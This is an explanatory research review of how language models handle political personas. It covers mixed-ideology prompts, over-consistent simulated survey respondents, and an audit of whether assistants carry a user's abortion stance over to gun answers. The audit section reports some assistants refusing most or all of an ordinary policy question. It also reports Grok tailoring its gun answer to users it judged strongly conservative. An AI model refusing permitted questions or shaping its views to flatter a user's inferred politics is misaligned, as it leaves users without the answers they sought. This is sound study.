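In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 short persona descriptions with no added ideological label, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and measured how much of each quadrant the answers covered. In the three models with at least 70 billion parameters, average coverage was 31 percent for the authoritarian left and 38 percent for the libertarian right, compared with 44 percent for the authoritarian right and 59 percent for the libertarian left.

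In the four smaller models, coverage was 26 percent for the libertarian right and 11 percent for the authoritarian right. Models usually start on the libertarian left, so coverage depends on a quadrant's distance from that starting point as well as on whether the quadrant is mixed. Coverage doesn't measure how many personas landed in each quadrant, and most landed on the libertarian left.

### Naming both axes in one prompt

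*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* tests seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The models answered 70 questions in the style of 8values under 12 persona descriptions of 70 to 250 words. Each description pushed the model towards the economic left, the economic right, social liberty or social authority, at one of three intensities.

None of the 12 contexts asked for a mixed position, but the answers tended to move on both the economic axis and the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition, and they clustered in the left-progressive and right-traditional regions. The balance between the axes varied by model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, moving 22 points on economics and 12 on society. In Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max, making a left-wing economic prompt more radical weakened the economic shift while the society score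 kept moving.

Two follow-up tests used personas defined on two axes at once. One paired economics with government (liberty versus authority), and the other paired economics with society. Each persona corresponded to one corner of a square with sides of 100 points, whose centre is 71 points from every corner. On average, the models ended 35 points from the consistent corners and 41 from the mixed ones in the government test, and 35 and 45 points away in the society test. They ended farther from the mixed corners in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was Grok 4.3 in the government test.

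Although the mixed quadrants were harder to reach, GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen landed in all four requested quadrants on the government version. Their average distances from the mixed corners were 32 to 39 points, or about halfway from the centre to the extreme on each axis. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong hypothesis, because one score cannot firmly produce both left-wing authority and right-wing liberty. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed much closer to their usual positions whichever quadrant the prompt requested.

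The questionnaire could account for some of the gap, since many of its items count towards more than one axis. The Political Compass results don't have that problem, because each question on that test counts towards one axis at most.

A model's starting lean can also create a gap. Suppose a model treats the two axes independently and falls 25 points short of the requested corner on each, but also leans 10 points to the left and 10 towards progress. It ends up 21 points from the left-progressive corner and 49 from the right-traditional one, for an average of 35. It ends up 38 points from each mixed corner, and the 3-point difference comes entirely from the lean. To produce the full 10-point gap on the society version, the model would need to lean about 20 points on both axes while playing every persona.

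### Questions the prompt leaves open

A model can fail to state the position given in the prompt, or it can state that position but stop answering in character on questions the prompt didn't mention. Liu and colleagues measured only the first kind of failure. The compass tests mostly measure something in between, because the persona gives a general outlook that the model has to apply to specific statements about punishment or religion.

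The government version of the follow-up test shows more clearly how models answer questions on topics the prompt doesn't mention. Its prompts described positions on the economy and government but not on progress or tradition. Each model's society score still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, compared with 50 to 83 points for the economic score.

The mixed personas caused little of this movement towards tradition. Only the right-wing authoritarian persona moved the models across the midpoint to the traditional side. The left-wing authoritarian and right-wing libertarian personas left every model on the progressive side, where it had started. The models seem to have filled in traditional views only when both cues suggested a familiar type of conservative.

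If single issues work the same way, a model that supports gun control and abortion restrictions on request may still give its usual liberal answers on taxes and immigration. Whether that is a failure depends on the character the user had in mind. The user could make this clearer by also stating the character's views on those issues.

### What the gap says about directions

None of these studies compared the directions for different issues inside a model. QuirkyMind trains an internal state, but its tests score only the model's answers. The gap between mixed and consistent personas could come from vague prompts, scarce training examples or entangled directions.

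The wording of a persona matters at least sometimes. When Bernardelle and colleagues added the label "left-libertarian" to their personas, three of the four smaller models moved towards liberty on social questions but to the right on economics. Americans often use "libertarian" for supporters of free markets, so that word may have influenced the models more than "left" did. All the larger models moved left as intended. Debevc and colleagues found that detailed descriptions let larger models express a wider range of positions, mainly on economics, but made no difference for models below 8 billion parameters. Vague personas are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it persisted in the follow-up tests, which used personas of about 200 words. However, those tests used only one wording for each persona.

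Scarce examples and entangled directions are harder to tell apart as explanations, because a model trained on few examples of a combination of views may learn overlapping directions for those views. Liu and colleagues found larger gaps for more divisive positions, which fits both explanations.

The Political Compass results are more informative because mixed personas fell short only on social questions. If overlap between the economic and social directions were the only cause, one would expect them to fall short on economic questions too, since cosine similarity is symmetric. Entanglement could still contribute if later layers use the economic direction to answer social questions but don't use the social direction to answer economic ones. The choice of social questions could also produce the pattern.

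Researchers could separate these explanations by testing many pairs of issues in one open model. For each pair, they would put the mixed persona in the prompt, measure the cosine between the two issue directions, and record how often survey respondents hold that combination of views. If the model fails more often on pairs with higher cosines, even when the combinations are equally common, entanglement is probably part of the cause. Researchers could also add a few example answers to the prompt. If that closed the gap while the cosines stayed the same, wording or unfamiliarity would be a better explanation. Examples might help, since Graham and colleagues' prompt of right-wing economics answers was enough to give GPT-4.1 a mixed stance.

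## Are simulated people more consistent than real ones?

A model that links support for gun control with support for abortion rights may be representing Americans accurately, since people who support one are more likely to support the other. The link is a fault only if it is stronger in the model than in the people it represents, and real people's positions on different issues are only weakly correlated.

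### How loosely real opinions fit together

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, distinguished two kinds of constraint. Static constraint is how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one attitude would lead the person to change others. In experiments on language models, correlations between answers measure static constraint, while steering and fine-tuning test dynamic constraint.

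Converse argued that politicians and activists have far more constraint than the public. A legislator who insists on cutting taxes will probably oppose expanding welfare, but a voter who backs that legislator for the tax cuts may want more welfare. American adults at the time who favoured more welfare services tended to be the keenest on cutting taxes.

Converse thought that logic explains little of why people who hold one political position tend to hold certain others. A few people work out which positions belong together, and others receive those positions in "packages" that come to seem natural. People who ignore politics may never learn these packages. People who write about politics are probably more engaged than average, so a model trained on their text could learn packages that much of the public never picked up.

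Even political elites may have only static constraint. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint in an elite sample whose opinions went together in the usual way. They suggest that other people may be more likely to chide elites for inconsistent positions. GPT-3.5, by contrast, moved to the right on all six topics after training on crime and guns alone.

Voters' positions can also become more closely tied to their party without becoming more closely tied to each other. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, used American election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to track how strongly positions on each issue correlated with party identification and with positions on other issues. The correlation with party rose substantially, but they found little evidence that the correlation between issues did. They argue that this happened because voters mostly re-sorted themselves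 between the parties.

Suppose the public divides into four equal groups based on two issues. One group is left on both, one is right on both, and the other two are left on one and right on the other. At first, every group splits evenly between Democrats and Republicans, so party and the two issues are all uncorrelated. Then everyone who is left on both issues joins the Democrats and everyone who is right on both joins the Republicans, while the mixed groups stay split. Three quarters of Democrats are now on the left on each issue, compared with a quarter of Republicans, so the correlation between party and each issue is 0.5. The correlation between the two issues is still zero because nobody has changed their position on either one.

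The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013) argues that sorting and polarization are two aspects of the same phenomenon. It points to a stronger link between party and issue positions among most of the public, not just activists. But in the example above, that link grew without the issues becoming more closely related to each other.

### Four answers from each person

A more recent survey seems to show that Americans' political views vary along at least two dimensions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each, chosen at random from 20 that included abortion and gun control. A principal component analysis found a liberal–conservative dimension, but the second component explained almost as much variation as the first. Views on labour unions and the death penalty aligned more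 closely with the second.

The near tie is weak evidence, because 80 percent of the table was blank. Only about 235 people answered both issues in any given pair. If the analysis filled the blanks with average values, that would have shrunk every correlation to about a sixth of its real size. For example, if all the real correlations were 0.3, the first component would have nearly ten times the variance of the second with complete answers, but only twice as much with the blanks filled in this way. Stray and colleagues attribute the clusters in their plot to asking each person about only four issues.

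The correlations between pairs of issues are better evidence, and all of them were positive once the researchers scored the liberal answer to every question in the same direction. Most respondents still gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, but seven in eight would have done so if everyone had answered the four questions by tossing a coin. A majority with mixed views is therefore compatible with a fair amount of constraint.

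### Simulated respondents follow the party line

Researchers now use language models to imitate survey samples by describing a person to a model and asking it to answer as that person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared such answers with those of the real respondents. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

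The comparison used three American surveys: one on five policy areas, including climate and taxes, the 2024 General Social Survey, and one on federal spending. The table shows each simulated public relative to the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations are between questions on different issues.

| Model and survey | Correlation across issues | Variance explained by party | Spread within parties |
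|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B, policy | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-26B, spending | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

The General Social Survey questions covered both guns and abortion, along with inequality, civil liberties and trust in institutions. In Qwen, the correlations on these questions were more than twice as high as they should have been, and in Gemma they were more than three times as high. GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent closed model from OpenAI, was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all of a person's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent.

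Bang and colleagues break the problem into three parts: opinions on unrelated issues are too strongly correlated, the parties are too far apart, and members of the same party are too alike. To separate these, they adjusted the answers so that each party's distribution on every question matched the real one. On the policy survey, this reduced the correlation ratio from 1.73 to 1.21 in Qwen and from 2.80 to 2.03 in Gemma. Exaggerated differences between the parties therefore account for most of the excess correlation in Qwen, but less than half of it in Gemma.

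The rest comes from simulated members of each party whose answers are too consistent across issues. The stated ideology may contribute, since some Democrats are more liberal than others and a model could apply that difference to every issue. Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views only lowered the correlations by about 15 percent at most, and made members of the same party even more alike.

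### How noise hides the problem

Random answers weaken correlations, so a model can appear less rigid simply by being less predictable. Let r be the correlation between two of a person's stable opinions, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the reliabilities of the two answers, meaning the share of each answer's variance that comes from lasting differences between people. The correlation a survey observes is

r √(ρ₁ρ₂)

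If two stable opinions correlate at 0.6 and each is measured with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3. A simulated public can therefore match a correlation of 0.3 observed among real people even if its stable opinions are far too consistent.

Bang and colleagues tried the usual ways of adding variety to respondents simulated with Qwen, such as sampling less likely answers more often or giving each persona a life story. The versions that did best on their combined test of correlations and reliability reached only 33 to 59 percent of human reliability on the policy survey. When real respondents answered the same questions again ten days later, 8.1 percent of their answers had crossed the midpoint of the scale. For the simulated respondents, the figure was 15 to 18 percent.

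The researchers then raised the probability of Qwen's most likely answers until it was about as reliable as people. For the ordinary personas, with party distributions matched, the correlation ratio rose from 1.21 to 1.66, so unreliability had masked much of the excess correlation.

On the policy survey, Gemma's ordinary personas were about as reliable as people, and GPT-6.1-Sol's were at least as reliable, yet both models over-correlated more than Qwen did. So noise does not cause over-correlation, and adding noise would not fix it.

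### Answers for a typical member of the group

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found much the same problem in Europe. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. The persona explained variance in the models' answers equal to 61.7% of the total variance in human answers for Gemini and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini. The same information explained 19.2% among the real respondents.

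The models gave something close to the average answer for people with a given profile and missed individual differences, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for the profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the matched person. Repeating the questions didn't recover the individual differences, since the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the human variation that the persona left unexplained.

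The models also relied on a few attributes of the persona. Hiding the three most influential attributes removed about half of the variation that the persona explained. When the researchers hid only the most influential one, the second most influential became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions.

To count how many independent patterns the answers contained, they used the participation ratio,

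(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. For 15 questions, it runs from 1, when every answer follows one pattern, to 15, when no pattern dominates. The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The synthetic answers were flatter than human ones, but they still had far more than the single dimension that the strong hypothesis allows, even though some of the questions were not about politics.

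If the ratio was computed from correlations, these values imply a typical correlation between questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The models' correlations are thus 1.8 to 1.9 times the human one, near the low end of Bang and colleagues' range. Careless human answers could explain some of this gap, but they could explain all of it only if human reliability were just above 0.5. In the American policy survey, reliability was 0.65 to 0.75, depending on how strongly partisan people were.

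### Giving each persona its own exceptions

Bang and colleagues address this by giving each persona lasting differences from others in its party. Each receives a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics. For example, one strong Democrat persona was noticeably more conservative than similar people on taxes and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Following Converse, the researchers give personas with little interest in politics the most exceptions of this kind. They assign these traits at random, without using any real person's answers, and then sharpen the model's responses.

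With this method, Qwen's correlation ratio on the policy survey was 1.10 at 95 percent of human reliability. The table uses a stricter measure, the overall difference between the simulated and human sets of correlations, with reliability fixed at 90 percent of the human level. Two samples of real people also differ from each other, so the target is the size of that difference. The last column shows how far the method closed the gap between the best alternative and that target.

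| Survey and model | Human samples | Best alternative | New personas | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.65 | 48% |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.11 | 39% |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Policy, Gemma | 1.10 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 43% |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 66% |
| Spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 18% |

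The improvements on the spending survey could be due to chance. On the policy survey, replacing the political traits with hobbies and daily routines gave much worse results, so longer descriptions don't explain the gain. Placing personas more precisely on one scale doesn't explain it either. When the researchers gave each persona its own ideology score instead, Qwen's error was 2.30, compared with 1.65 for the new personas.

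The remedy works only on issues named in the prompt. In one test, the prompts included exceptions on climate, banks and infrastructure but not on veterans' care or taxes. Qwen's correlations between the two unstated issues and the rest were still 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as the 1.55 for ordinary personas. Stating all five exceptions reduced this to 1.21. This is another reason to state both positions when asking for a mixed stance.

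GPT-6.1-Sol improved only partly. When the researchers adjusted its answers to match the overall distribution for each question, the error fell from 3.91 to 2.47. When they matched the distributions within each party, the new personas had a larger error than ordinary ones (2.22 against 1.91). The model applied each stated exception to every question on that issue, so its answers within an issue became about twice as strongly correlated as people's.

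Simulated respondents also react too strongly to what they read. Bang and colleagues showed them news-style passages on crime, terrorism, health care or the economy, then asked about federal spending. A passage shifted real people's answers on its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average. It shifted ordinary personas' answers by 0.64 in Qwen and 0.45 in Gemma, and the new personas' answers by 0.39 and 0.31. The shift on the other topics would help measure dynamic constraint, but the researchers include it only in an overall error score.

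### From abortion to guns in one conversation

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether something similar happens when an assistant talks to a user. Each scripted user revealed one of five positions on abortion, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, over several messages. The users asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. They then asked the assistant to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal. Finally, they asked whether people should "just have free access to guns", again pressing twice.

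GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the gun answers from 0 for free access to 10 for strict control. The slope in the table is the change in that score for each step towards the liberal end of the abortion scale. A positive slope means that support for gun control rose with more liberal positions on abortion, which is the usual left–right pattern.

| Assistant | Slope | Answer to strongly conservative users | Answer to strongly liberal users | Refused |
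|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.04 | 5.67 | 5.52 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.01 | 4.70 | 4.97 | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.27 | 3.08 | 4.46 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.07 | 2.54 | 2.99 | 38% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.01 | 5.33 | 5.43 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | – | – | 100% |

Only Grok's answers varied with the user's position on abortion, and nearly all of the effect came from strongly conservative users. Its answers to every other group scored between 4.5 and 5.3 on average. Grok replied with just "Yes" to free access in 16 of its 46 answers to strongly conservative users, in 6 percent of its answers to moderately conservative users, and in none of its answers to liberals.

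The size of the slope depends on the judge. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as 0, which gave a slope of 0.43. Claude scored both a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" as 5, and its slope of 0.11 was not statistically significant. Claude's scoring makes little sense for this question, so the count of "Yes" answers is better evidence than either slope.

The order of the questions made carry-over more likely, because each assistant had just estimated the user's overall politics when guns came up. The result shows that Grok can apply such an estimate to a new issue, but not how often it would do so without being asked for the estimate first.

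The null result for GPT-5.5 is informative because the conditions were so favourable. Its average answer on abortion ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. Its gun answers differed by only 0.15 points between the same groups, and in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 had also ranked the users correctly from conservative to liberal, but it adapted to them on abortion without doing the same on guns.

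The other null results are less informative. Gemma refused every gun question, and Claude refused most of them. DeepSeek's estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Grok's. Mistral's slope was precisely estimated and close to zero, but the estimate uses only the roughly half of its answers that took a position.

The question's wording may also have hidden small shifts, since someone who wants background checks and someone who wants to ban handguns would both say no to free access. GPT-5.5's result also doesn't show that its internal directions for guns and abortion are separate, because its training as an assistant could keep its gun answers steady whatever the geometry of its activations.
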